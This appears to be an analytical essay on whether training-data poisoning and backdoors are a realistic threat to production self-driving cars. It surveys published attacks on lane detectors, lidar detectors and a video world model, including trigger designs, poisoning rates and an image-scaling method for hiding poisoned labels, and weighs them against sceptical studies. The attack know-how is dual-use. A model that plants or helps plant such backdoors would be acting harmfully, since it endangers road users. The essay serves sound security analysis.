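# How plausible is training-data poisoning against production self-driving cars?

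## How driving systems are trained and where poisoned data could enter

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately alters some of a machine-learning model's training data, or the labels attached to it, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Driving software is an obvious target because it relies on neural networks that learn from large collections of recorded driving, and because its mistakes can kill people. Researchers have repeatedly poisoned academic driving models, but nobody has publicly documented a case against a production system. A production system here means driving software, whether for driver assistance or robotaxis, in vehicles sold to the public or carrying paying passengers.

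The data an attacker would have to alter depends on how the driving software works. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from systems with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control towards "end-to-end" models, which map sensor readings directly to driving actions. A perception module learns from images with labels such as "stop sign". An end-to-end model may learn by imitating recorded drivers, in which case an attacker would have to corrupt the recorded behaviour, for example so that a car rolls through a junction where it should have stopped.

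### From a camera frame to a software update

A camera frame used for training, such as one showing a stop sign, may come from a developer's own car or from a customer's. Tesla uses both sources. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) says it runs clearly marked test cars to gather road data, and it also collects data from cars it has sold. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* says owners must opt in before their cars send "fleet learning" recordings, which last at most 30 seconds and are not linked to the owner or the vehicle. The missing link protects privacy, but it presumably also makes a doctored clip harder to trace to its sender. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, learns mostly from its own fleet. It once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by Waymo, reports far more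 driverless miles than manually driven ones.

Most recorded frames never reach training, because developers select. The team behind *AXE* (2026), a research entry in a simulated-driving challenge, worked from a labelled subset of about 10,000 clips in an NVIDIA collection of about 300,000, and ended up keeping 1,400. Xu and colleagues condense the common selection criteria into a score for the value of a scenario *s*:

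$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s|\theta) + w_d D(s|\mathcal{D}_{train})$

Here *R* measures how dangerous the scenario is, *U* how unsure the current model θ is about it, and *D* how far it lies from the data already in the training set; the *w* terms are weights. The formula summarises ideas from the literature and is not any company's documented rule, but it suggests that selection could either hinder or help an attacker. An ordinary stop sign in daylight scores low and will probably be dropped, while one with a strange sticker scores higher because it is rare.

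The frame then needs a label, in this case a box around the sign and the words "stop sign". People do some of this work, often at outside firms called annotation vendors. The Dutch research group SOMO cites a 2025 investigation by the news site Equal Times, which found workers in the Philippines labelling data for Google's self-driving division through the vendor Scale AI. Software does a growing share of the labelling. Tesla built an automatic labelling pipeline because human labellers could not keep up with its multi-camera video models, according to remarks by the company's Ashok Elluswamy reported in Inside Autonomous Vehicles. Labelling software makes mistakes too. In the paper *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Qualcomm engineers Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) note that these errors are unpredictable and that human review is slow, so they add another automated check for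 wrong labels.

Some pipelines also use labels to train the model that does the labelling. The *DriveFoundry* (2026) pipeline, for example, feeds verified human corrections into both the annotation model and the driving data. A malicious correction that passed verification could in principle train the annotation model to make an error, which it would then repeat on frames the attacker never touched.

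Before training, the developer sets part of the labelled data aside as a test set. Abbaspour and colleagues insist that this set must share nothing with the training data, not even neighbouring frames of one video, because overlap inflates the measured accuracy. Training then adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, then distils them by training smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. The stop-sign frame may therefore influence the software in the car only indirectly, through a teacher model. One component, which interprets unusual scenes, builds on Google's general-purpose Gemini model. Waymo also trains its driving software by trial and error in simulation, with rewards and penalties.

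Testing comes next and overlaps with training. The simulator Waymo (2026) presented in February generates artificial camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and Waymo's software covers billions of virtual miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Waymo then uses a readiness review to decide on release, and continues monitoring afterwards. Tesla sends new versions to customers' cars through their wireless data connections.

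The cycle then starts again. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a largely automated loop in which software flags poor driving, extracts the relevant recordings and labels them, and the company retrains the model, runs it in simulation and puts it through its safety framework. If an attacker gets a bad frame into this loop, the developer will therefore replace the affected model, perhaps before anyone has used the weakness.

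### What poisoning could do to one stop sign

If an attacker relabels a large number of stop signs as speed-limit signs, the trained model gets worse at recognizing stop signs everywhere, including in the developer's test set, so somebody notices. When poisoning degrades a model indiscriminately, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls it "availability poisoning" in its commonly used taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and says that ordinary performance measures such as accuracy usually reveal it. Limiting the damage to one class of object doesn't make the attack much harder to detect. *BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning, discusses an earlier attack in which altering 10% of the training data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time, and notes that a validation set would expose such a model before anyone used it.

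A backdoor avoids this problem. It is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or a situation. If it is a yellow sticker, for example, the attacker adds the sticker to some stop-sign frames, labels those frames "speed limit" and leaves the plain stop signs alone. The model learns to recognise plain stop signs correctly and to treat a yellow sticker as meaning "speed limit". The poisoning rate, the share of the training data the attacker has altered, can stay well below the level at which general performance collapses.

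The *BadNets* experiment used this set-up. The poisoned detector classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. This is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error. On clean signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unpoisoned data. A release test that measured only average accuracy would show little difference between the two.

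The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it is, however. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and a developer who checks each class separately might well investigate the drop. The more basic reason a backdoor can pass testing is that a test set without yellow stickers on stop signs cannot reveal the behaviour. Even if stickered signs do appear in the test set, they will carry the attacker's labels if the developer drew them from the same contaminated pool, and the backdoor's answer will be scored as correct.

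NIST also recognises targeted poisoning, which makes a model err on a few particular inputs and needs no added pattern. A car never records quite the same image of a junction twice, so the attacker would have to make the error persist at that junction across changing light and angles. The junction itself would then act as the trigger, which makes the attack close to a backdoor.

Anyone who opens a frame showing a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see the mistake. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem by altering examples but keeping their labels correct, so a label check finds nothing wrong. In the stop-sign case, an attacker would put the yellow sticker on pictures of speed-limit signs and keep the "speed limit" label, hoping the model learns to treat the sticker itself as evidence of a speed limit. The model should then misclassify a stop sign that carries the same sticker.

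This fails when done naively. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the equivalent on ordinary image classes and found that, even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. The model could already recognise the pictures by their normal features, so it learned to rely little on the trigger. Slightly distorting the poisoned pictures solved this by making them harder to classify by those features, so that the trigger became easier to learn. NIST judges that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but make more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can control.

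Stickers on stop signs are also used in runtime attacks, which are easy to confuse with poisoning but reach a finished system only through what its sensors pick up. One such attack places an adversarial patch in the scene, a printed pattern computed to make a trained model err. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) showed that these patches can make an image classifier ignore everything else in view and report a class of the attacker's choice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews work in which Evtimov and colleagues used computed stickers to make a classifier mistake a real stop sign for a "Speed Limit 45" sign without altering its training data.

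A backdoor sticker can be any cheap yellow square because the model has been trained to respond to it, whereas a patch has to be carefully designed to exploit weaknesses the model already has. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. The attacker has to get poisoned data into the dataset and later put a sticker on a sign.

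### Who could alter the data

In security research, a threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. What an attacker can change in a driving system depends largely on which stage of the process they can access, from recording camera data to installing the trained model in the car.

- Staff who choose clips, correct labels or run training jobs can tamper with any of these, and an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access in this way is an insider.
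- Annotation vendors' workers control many of the labels, though usually not the pictures.
- Suppliers of pretrained models, which developers adapt instead of starting from nothing, could deliver a network that already contains a backdoor.
- Public datasets are open to tampering by whoever contributes to them or hosts them, and NIST warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of those used for training.
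- Customer fleets record whatever stands beside the road, so an attacker could stage stickered signs for them to film.
- Outside intruders who break into a developer's or vendor's systems gain the powers of whichever accounts they take over.

The supplier of a pretrained model may have altered the network's parameters directly, which NIST classes as model poisoning, but the driving developer inherits the same hidden behaviour either way. The fleet route is unusual because it requires no access to any computer. Kunjavskij's student seminar paper, *Cybersecurity in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence for Self Driving Vehicles*, summarises a simulated version. The attacker buys billboard space beside traffic lights and shows a different picture for red, amber and green while the developer gathers data. Labellers mark the lights correctly, but the model learns to use the billboards as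 a clue, and the attacker later swaps which picture appears with which colour. Kunjavskij considers direct poisoning infeasible because companies keep their training data off limits, but the paper assumes they guard it well and offers no evidence that they do.

### Supervised cars and driverless cars

The same wrong output has different consequences in different vehicles. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks, uses the standard scale from the engineering body SAE, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is level 2, or driver assistance, so a person must watch the road. The car can sound an alert if its cabin camera detects inattention. If the car fails to slow for a stickered stop sign, the driver may brake in time, but only if they are looking and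 realise early enough that the car is not going to stop.

Waymo's robotaxis operate at level 4, which means they are driverless within the areas and conditions they are designed for. No human driver is available to take over, so the system has to correct its own errors. The cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps, and have a separate onboard layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. If a camera model misses a stop sign, a map that already contains the sign could make up for it. It is less clear how independent the checking layer would be. In Waymo's 2025 description, one part of its foundation model generates the vehicle's paths and also produces signals for validating them, so a perception error might affect both.

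### Five conditions for a successful attack

For poisoning to hurt anyone on the road, five things have to happen in turn.

1. The data gets in. The attacker's frames or labels pass selection and quality checks and end up in a set that the developer really uses for training.
2. The effect survives training. The link between the yellow sticker and the wrong answer has to persist through large amounts of clean data, later retraining and, at a company like Waymo, distillation into a smaller model.
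3. The model ships. Simulation, road tests and the readiness review fail to expose the backdoor, and the affected version goes out to vehicles.
4. The trigger appears on the road. Somebody puts the sticker on a stop sign, and a car running that version films it clearly enough, before an update has removed the weakness.
5. The vehicle's error causes harm. The car does not stop, no driver, map or checking layer makes up for it, and somebody is in the way.

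The attack fails if any step fails, so its overall probability is the product of five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. If each were 50%, the attack would work about 3% of the time. The 50% is only illustrative, and the real probabilities could be much higher or lower. They also depend heavily on the attacker. An engineer with access to the training set may know which tests the model will face and choose a trigger that none of them includes, whereas a stranger putting stickers on signs would be guessing at each of the first three steps.

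## The case that poisoning is a live threat

The case for taking poisoning seriously rests on four claims: many people handle the training data, a well-made backdoor doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, one poisoned model reaches a whole fleet, and the attacker chooses when to trigger the backdoor. If these claims are true, the five conditions for a successful attack are easier to meet than they seem.

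Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) write in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* that a malicious annotation vendor could easily poison a dataset. They add that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has warned of this threat. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, are sceptical of the vendor route because developers either review outside labels or keep the labelling in-house. But an attacker may not need access to the data. *MIRAGE* describes someone who attaches an object to a few cars and waits for a data-collection vehicle to drive past and record it.

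Once poisoned data is in the training set, the developer has little reason to look for it. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that a backdoor leaves performance on clean validation data unaffected and that only the attacker knows how to activate it. Their own experiments show small drops in performance, but a developer could probably mistake a drop of a percentage point for ordinary variation between training runs.

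A runtime attack, such as a sticker computed to fool the model, affects only the cars that pass it, whereas a poisoned model reaches every car that installs the update. The attacker can make the trigger very specific. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that label every pixel of a road scene, and describes a backdoor that makes the model label a car as road only if the car is red and carries the trigger. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger for a simulated attack is a coordinated pattern of movements by several other vehicles, with extra training to stop anything else from setting off the backdoor. A tester who didn't know the pattern would be unlikely to produce it by chance.

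However, the more people an attack is meant to reach, the harder its timing is to control. The fault may be in every car, but a sticker is only on one sign, so harming many people at once takes either many stickers or a trigger found in ordinary traffic, such as a common type of lorry. The developer's test drives will probably encounter a common trigger too. An attacker with a single target, such as one person's route to work, doesn't have this problem.

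### Lane detection: traffic cones and mud

Han and colleagues built the first physical backdoor against lane detection, the function that finds the boundaries a car should stay between. Their trigger is a pair of traffic cones near the edge of the neighbouring lane, one upright and one lying on its side. Cones are too common to look suspicious, but the researchers found no pair arranged like this when they searched several driving datasets.

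They poisoned the data in two ways. In the simpler version, the attacker pastes the cones into some frames and redraws a lane boundary so that it bends in the wrong direction. A person checking the labels could notice this, so the other version hides the change. It exploits the fact that developers shrink images to a standard size before training. The attacker takes a correctly labelled frame of a right-hand bend and alters its pixels very slightly, in such a way that shrinking turns it into a different picture: a left-hand bend with the two cones beside it. The label still describes a right-hand bend, so the model learns to get the direction wrong when the cones are there. To find the altered frame $s_0^*$, the attacker solves

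$\arg\min_{s_0^*} \left( \|s_0^* - s_0\|_2 + \|\text{scale}(s_0^*) - s_1^t\|_2 \right)$

where $s_0$ is the original right-hand bend and $s_1^t$ is the left-hand bend with cones. The first term keeps the altered frame looking like the original, and the second makes its shrunken version match the malicious picture. The attacker has to guess how the developer shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that the authors examined used one of two standard methods.

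Han and colleagues' attack succeeded about 96% of the time on a public dataset with less than 3% of the training data poisoned. They then tried it on two unmanned vehicles with off-the-shelf driving software, one of them a development kit for Baidu's Apollo system. The compromised model made the vehicle cross its lane and hit a roadside bush. This is the only one of the four main demonstrations in this section in which a poisoned model steered a real vehicle, but the vehicles were research platforms and the researchers installed the model themselves.

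A cone's appearance changes with the angle and the light, which makes it an unreliable trigger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, instead used shapeless mud spots on the road or the lens, and beat the average success rate of earlier attacks by about 25 points.

Liao and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Changan, then made the trigger blend in better. Their method, DBALD, measures how much changes at each point of the image affect the lane detector's error, and picks a sensitive patch of road. An image generator adds a little mud or a small traffic cone there, and is penalized for disturbing the lane markings or the surroundings. The attacker also changes the labels by moving the lanes 60 pixels sideways, rotating them by 9 degrees or deleting them.

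The attack poisoned 10% of each dataset, or roughly 8,800 images in CULane, a set of complex urban scenes, and 360 in TuSimple, a much smaller highway set. Average success across four lane detectors was 81–95% on TuSimple but only 67–76% on CULane. A reimplementation of Han and colleagues' attack in the same study reached 63–69% on CULane and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 to 7.6 points. The reimplementation may understate what that attack can do, but the earlier figure of 96% probably doesn't carry over to crowded city streets. All these success rates count lane points that moved where the attacker wanted, or lanes that vanished, rather than driving errors.

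Liao and colleagues tested the attack physically by photographing cones on four closed roads, by day and by night. The attack's success rate was 57% across 100 images, and it dropped to 45–49% when they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions. They did not use the output to steer a car. They also assume that the attacker has the original training data and knows which detector the victim will use.

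One of their results supports the claim that automated review would miss such data. They used Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, to look for anomalies in poisoned images, and it flagged only 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. But cones and mud are not very unusual on a road. The wrong label reveals the poisoning, and a reviewer who sees the lane lines drawn over the picture has a fair chance of noticing that they are 60 pixels off in an image 1,640 pixels wide.

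### Lidar and predicted traffic

If only the camera model has a backdoor, the car's lidar might catch the error, so researchers have attacked lidar detectors too. Parsons and Li describe an earlier lidar backdoor, from 2022, that was triggered by a physical object and worked in the real world but required false labels. Their own attack, Mirage, keeps every label correct.

The attacker trains a separate lidar detector and computes a cluster of 250 points that makes that detector report a car. The attacker then adds this cluster to real cars in the victim's training data, where the label "car" is still correct, and the victim's detector learns to treat the cluster as a sign of a car. Later, the attacker attaches an object with the same shape to a pedestrian or cyclist.

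Parsons and Li poisoned only 16 of 3,260 training frames (about 0.5%) from KITTI, a standard research dataset, and used the poisoned set to further train an already trained PointPillars detector. The detector then misclassified as cars 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists who carried the trigger. In nearly all the other cases, it failed to detect the person at all.

Sixteen frames is very few, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that the poisoning caused the errors. The paper doesn't report how an unpoisoned detector reacts to the same cluster. Because the cluster was designed to make a detector see a car, it may work partly as a runtime attack, like a three-dimensional adversarial patch. Even when a model was poisoned and tested with the same random cluster, it labeled 42% of the people as cars and missed the rest.

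The detector also got worse on clean data. Its mean average precision, a standard score that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 63.6 to 57.5. Parsons and Li blame the extra training, not the poison. They may be right, because the score fell further with the random cluster, but they did not check this by giving the detector the same extra training on clean data.

The attack was weaker against SECOND, a detector that represents the scene differently. With 10% of the data poisoned, the computed cluster produced false cars 47.5% of the time and the random one 56.5%. These figures, like the 73%, include low-confidence detections. With a stricter confidence threshold, the computed cluster succeeded more often than the random one, at 25.5% against 8%. All of these tests added the extra points to recorded scans by computer. Parsons and Li have designed a physical trigger made of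 chrome balls on thin black struts, but have not built it.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a video world model, which uses the last few camera frames to predict how the scene will develop. A planner uses the prediction to choose the car's path. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into four consecutive training frames and leaves the next four unchanged, with no rider. The model learns that when this rider appears, the road will soon be clear. The planner then receives a prediction of an empty road and keeps going, even though the attacker never touched its training labels.

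The researchers tested this on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with an open-source world model called VaViM and its matching planner, VaVAM. With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the rider vanished and the planner drove on in 86.2% of triggered tests, compared with 12.5% for a model trained further on clean data only. With 2.5% poisoned, the rate was still 70%. On clean scenes, the poisoned model did slightly better than the clean one on video quality and path error. This is better evidence than Mirage that a backdoor can leave normal performance intact, because it includes an unpoisoned model for comparison.

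It has weaknesses too, though. The planner proposed paths for recorded scenes and no car followed them, so the tests can't show whether the system would have corrected itself as the rider came closer. The number of tests is also unclear, because an appendix lists 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting, but no whole number out of 28 gives 86.2%. The failure also occurred without the exact trigger, 24.6% of the time with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle, so a developer who tested with enough ordinary cyclists might notice that something was wrong.

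| Attack | System and data | Share poisoned | Trigger | Success rate | Performance without the trigger | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Four lane detectors, public dataset | Under 3% | Two traffic cones | About 96% | Down 2.5–7.6 points in the later rerun on CULane with 10% poisoned | Recorded images and two unmanned research vehicles |
| Liao and colleagues | Four lane detectors, CULane and TuSimple | 10% | Mud; cones in the road test | 67–76% on CULane, 81–95% on TuSimple | Down 0.8–3.1 points on CULane, 0.1–1.5 on TuSimple | Recorded images; 100 photographs from closed roads (57%) |
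| Parsons and Li | PointPillars lidar detector, KITTI | 0.5% | Cluster of lidar points | 73% | Down 6.1 points | Recorded scans |
| Shuai and colleagues | VaViM world model with VaVAM planner, nuScenes | 5% | Delivery rider in yellow | 86.2% | Slightly better | Recorded video |

### What official and policy bodies argue

In 2021, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a poisoning scenario for automated cars in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues). In the scenario, an attacker puts up a sign shaped like a stop sign but with the word "SHOP" on it. Automated cars are unsure what it is, so they stop to be safe and report an anomaly. A human operator reviews the report and correctly tells the system not to stop for such signs. The attacker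 repeats this with different vehicles to make the correction more likely to enter the next update, then uses stickers to turn the T on real stop signs into an H.

The scenario exploits the fact that developers, for good reasons, collect the cases their model is unsure about and have people correct them. The attacker needs no false labels and no access to any computer. Dede and colleagues rate the potential impact as high because the error might cause unsafe manoeuvres. They rate the risk of the error spreading as only medium, although the update would carry it to the whole fleet. They think a robust process for validating anomalies could easily catch the attack.

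The report presents the scenario as hypothetical and does not test it. Its experiment fools an already trained traffic-sign detector with computed changes to the image, which is a runtime attack. According to the report, existing work on AI security in automated vehicles consisted of theory and experiments in laboratories and other controlled settings. The report is good evidence that European security experts considered poisoning plausible in 2021, but it adds no data on how well poisoning works.

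*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats poisoning as a strategic weapon. Many organisations build on the same public datasets and pretrained models, so an attacker who alters one of them can affect thousands of systems without breaking into any. For vehicles, Hershkovitz describes a "Trojan fleet", a small number of compromised cars that upload false sensor data until the central model misreads traffic signs or obstacles. A backdoor could then lie dormant for months or years until it is triggered by something that occurs only in a crisis, such as a pattern on an adversary's military vehicles. Routine peacetime testing would never include the trigger. The affected vehicles could include military convoys and emergency vehicles.

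According to the memorandum, data poisoning is no longer hypothetical. That may be true of AI in general, but none of its four cases involves a vehicle. They are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted through conversation in 2016; small changes to Wikipedia and LAION, a public image collection; a Russian-linked network that plants material online; and a study of the blood thinner warfarin, in which altered data distorted the recommended doses. Its one stop-sign example comes from research on stickers that fool a finished model, so it is also a runtime attack.

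Hershkovitz's only source for the Trojan fleet is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The threat concerns federated learning, in which many devices help train a shared model, but Tesla and Waymo say publicly that they collect recordings and train centrally. False recordings could still do damage there, but they would first have to pass selection and labelling. The memorandum's argument about cars is mostly by analogy.

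### What 28 organisations feared

Siva Kumar and other security staff at Microsoft asked people in industry directly. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, took them through a list of attacks on machine learning and asked each to pick the one that would affect it most. Ten picked poisoning, more than any other attack. Six picked theft of their model and four picked backdoored models, which the list treated separately. (The published counts add up to 29, so one of them must be slightly off.)

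None of the 28 organisations was a carmaker. Most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking, and the paper notes that they had no physical products like cars or drones. It gives this as a possible reason why none of them chose physical adversarial examples, the category that includes stickers on road signs. Researchers have fooled real cars with such examples, so the ranking doesn't measure danger on the road.

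The organisations' fear of poisoning is weak evidence of the risk. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked them which attack would do the most harm, not which was most likely. Only 5 of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so many were judging something they had barely come across. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect the chatbot Tay had made poisoning memorable, and one financial firm mentioned Tay. A security analyst at another organisation said the main threats were still targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

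The interviews are better evidence of how prepared organisations were. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. If carmakers also lacked these tools, they would have been easier to attack than their resources suggest. But the interviews can't establish whether this was true of carmakers, and the answers are more than six years old.

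### What nobody has shown on a production system

To affect a robotaxi or a car on sale, an attacker would have to get enough altered data into a training set that somebody else controls, and critics doubt that this is realistic. In all four main demonstrations, the researchers made the poisoned examples and added them to the training set themselves. The effect would also have to survive a much longer process of training and testing than the models in those demonstrations went through.

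The whole vehicle would also have to fail, not just one model inside it. Han and colleagues came closest to showing this, but their vehicles found the lane with a camera and had nothing like the combination of sensors, maps and safety checks in a Waymo car. The other three demonstrations produced only a wrong output on a computer. A driver-assistance system that relies mainly on cameras might act on such an output more readily, but a human driver would have a chance to step in.

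A developer could test whether poisoning would work on its own cars by having a trusted team slip altered clips into its normal data collection, follow them through selection, labelling, training and release tests, and then put the trigger in front of a car on a closed course. No company appears to have published such a test.

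## The case that poisoning is mainly academic, and a middle view

Researchers who poison a driving model usually start with access to its training set. Sceptics think getting that access is the hardest part of a real attack. They accept that backdoors work in experiments but doubt that many people could plant one in a commercial product. They also expect that anyone who could would have easier ways to do harm.

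### Attackers and their budgets

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known version of this argument. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would shift a model's output the most, and many published attacks depend on calculating it. The team, which included people from Meta and security companies, reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% didn't mention economics. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues add that only three papers gave a cost in dollars and that none included human effort in its cost measurements.

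Human effort can be a large part of the resources an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. Researchers often rank such attacks by the number of queries, meaning test submissions to the detector. The winning team used the fewest, 320, compared with 608 for the entrant in third place. But the winners were two people who took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12. The poisoning rate also leaves out human effort. An attacker who alters only 0.5% of a dataset might still spend months getting hired by an annotation vendor.

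Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at what criminals do in practice. In July 2022, a security company's phishing detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of them until they had found 100 that looked like possible attempts to fool the model. The tricks were mostly crude, such as blurring or cropping a logo or changing how the company's name appeared. The researchers admit in their slides that they cannot yet prove that no attacker used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection.

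Another criticism is that a deployed model is only one part of a larger system. At Facebook, the model that judges a post's content is the last of four layers of defence against spam. The earlier layers look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity, and a blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible. A driving model is also part of a larger system, and someone who poisoned its training data would get just as little feedback. They would have to wait for a new software release and then try the trigger on a real vehicle, which is easier with a car they own than with a robotaxi.

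Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on poisoning. All the case studies concern attempts to fool a finished model, and the simplest backdoors, such as a yellow sticker paired with a false label, require access and patience but no gradients. The argument about cost does apply to poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a real attacker wants the system to fail and will poison a dataset only if that is the best way to achieve this. They also say that a threat model involving altered training data should cover the parts of the system that collect the data, which none of the main driving demonstrations did.

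### A risk of roughly zero?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further. They ask which attacks an average company should worry about, and they express its exposure to each one as

$RE = p \times c_a$

where *p* is the probability of an attack and $c_a$ is the cost if it succeeds. For poisoning, they set *p* at about zero and the cost as large, which gives a risk of about zero. They call poisoning "unrealistic" for an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the system. For an attacker with complete knowledge they call it "impractical", because someone with that much access probably has easier ways to do damage.

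They also looked for real cases, mainly in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, and found no poisoning by an attacker with little or partial knowledge. They had excluded manual attacks, such as the corruption of the chatbot Tay. One of their eight cases was a facial-recognition service whose badly configured server exposed its training data and code to anyone. This created an opportunity for an attack, but the case includes no evidence that anyone altered the data.

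The conclusion depends almost entirely on the value of *p*, which Raff and colleagues chose by judgement. Whether *p* is zero or merely tiny hardly matters if the worst outcome is a wrongly approved loan, but it matters a lot if the worst outcome is a fleet of cars that ignores certain stop signs. Raff and colleagues say that their ratings describe a generic company and that an attack may be a more realistic concern for particular companies. They cite only one study, on facial recognition, for their claim that poisoning is often ineffective.

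Raff and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to cryptographically sign each piece of data together with its label, so that any later change to either becomes obvious. An attacker would then have to alter the data before it was labelled, or get hired as a labeller and avoid detection. This would protect stored data well, but it wouldn't stop someone who stages objects for a data-collection car or works for an annotation vendor. They reply that such an attacker could affect only new data, so the company could return to an older version, though that works only if the company discovers the attack.

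### What the poisoning literature assumes

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning. Cinà and colleagues write that poisoning already happens in practice, citing Microsoft's chatbot Tay and manipulated search suggestions, but parts of their review support the sceptical case.

They describe three situations in which poisoning is possible: the victim trains a new model on data from outside sources, adapts a pretrained model from an untrusted source, or pays another company to do the training. The first two arise because many organisations can't afford to collect and label enough data themselves. That is more true of a small start-up than of Waymo or Tesla, although even a large developer may depend on outsiders to label its data.

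Many of the studies also assume an attacker who knows everything about the data and the model. Cinà and colleagues consider this assumption useful for testing defences against the worst case, but not always realistic. An attacker without that knowledge usually trains a substitute model on similar data and hopes the attack also works on the real one. Among the driving papers, Liao and colleagues' attack on lane detection makes some of the more generous assumptions about what the attacker knows.

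The review also cites a comparison of poisoning attacks which found that the success of many depended heavily on the experimental setting. Similarly, Parsons and Li's lidar attack worked much less well on a second detector. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a company uses can't predict how well the attack will work.

However, the review's section on the limits of defences supports the other side. Cinà and colleagues counted around fifty defences tested against triggers made of a fixed patch, but only eleven tested against semantic triggers, which are meaningful features of the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. Only about a sixth of the defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Attackers had broken several defences by designing their poison to get around them. Traffic cones, mud and a delivery rider in yellow are closer to semantic triggers than to fixed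 patches. If sceptics are wrong about access, these defences may not catch the poisoned data.

### Who can reach the training data

Much of the sceptical case depends on how often outsiders can reach the data that companies train on. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry about this for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They ran the anonymous survey between April and July 2023 and recruited respondents through social media, online communities and personal contacts. About half of the respondents had models in production. Only 9.2%, or about 25 people, worked for a carmaker or an automotive supplier.

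Of all respondents, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. Only 4.7%, about 13 people, said outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs to the finished model, as a backdoor requires. Submitting inputs to a car's model is easy, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign. If this sample were typical of driving companies, the more relevant figure would be the 6.6% with publicly accessible data, which is still low.

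Grosse and colleagues then compared how much data attacks need with how much an outsider might influence. They took the attack figures from Cinà and colleagues, and used the share of training data from public sources as a rough guide to what an outsider could alter. Some ranges in the questionnaire didn't match those in the literature, so two of the figures for respondents are estimated upper limits. Of the respondents, 20.7% did not answer.

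| Share of training data | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Respondents who took this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 12 of 32 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 20 of 32 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | None | Under 30.3% |

Most of the papers altered 10–30% of the data, which was the least common range in practice. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker. That is probably right, but the mismatch between the ranges makes the research look slightly less realistic than it is. An attack that needs 20% of the data would also work against a company that takes 80% from public sources, if the attacker could influence enough of those sources. By Grosse and colleagues' count, an attack that needs 5% of the data could apply to 40.6% of the respondents' models.

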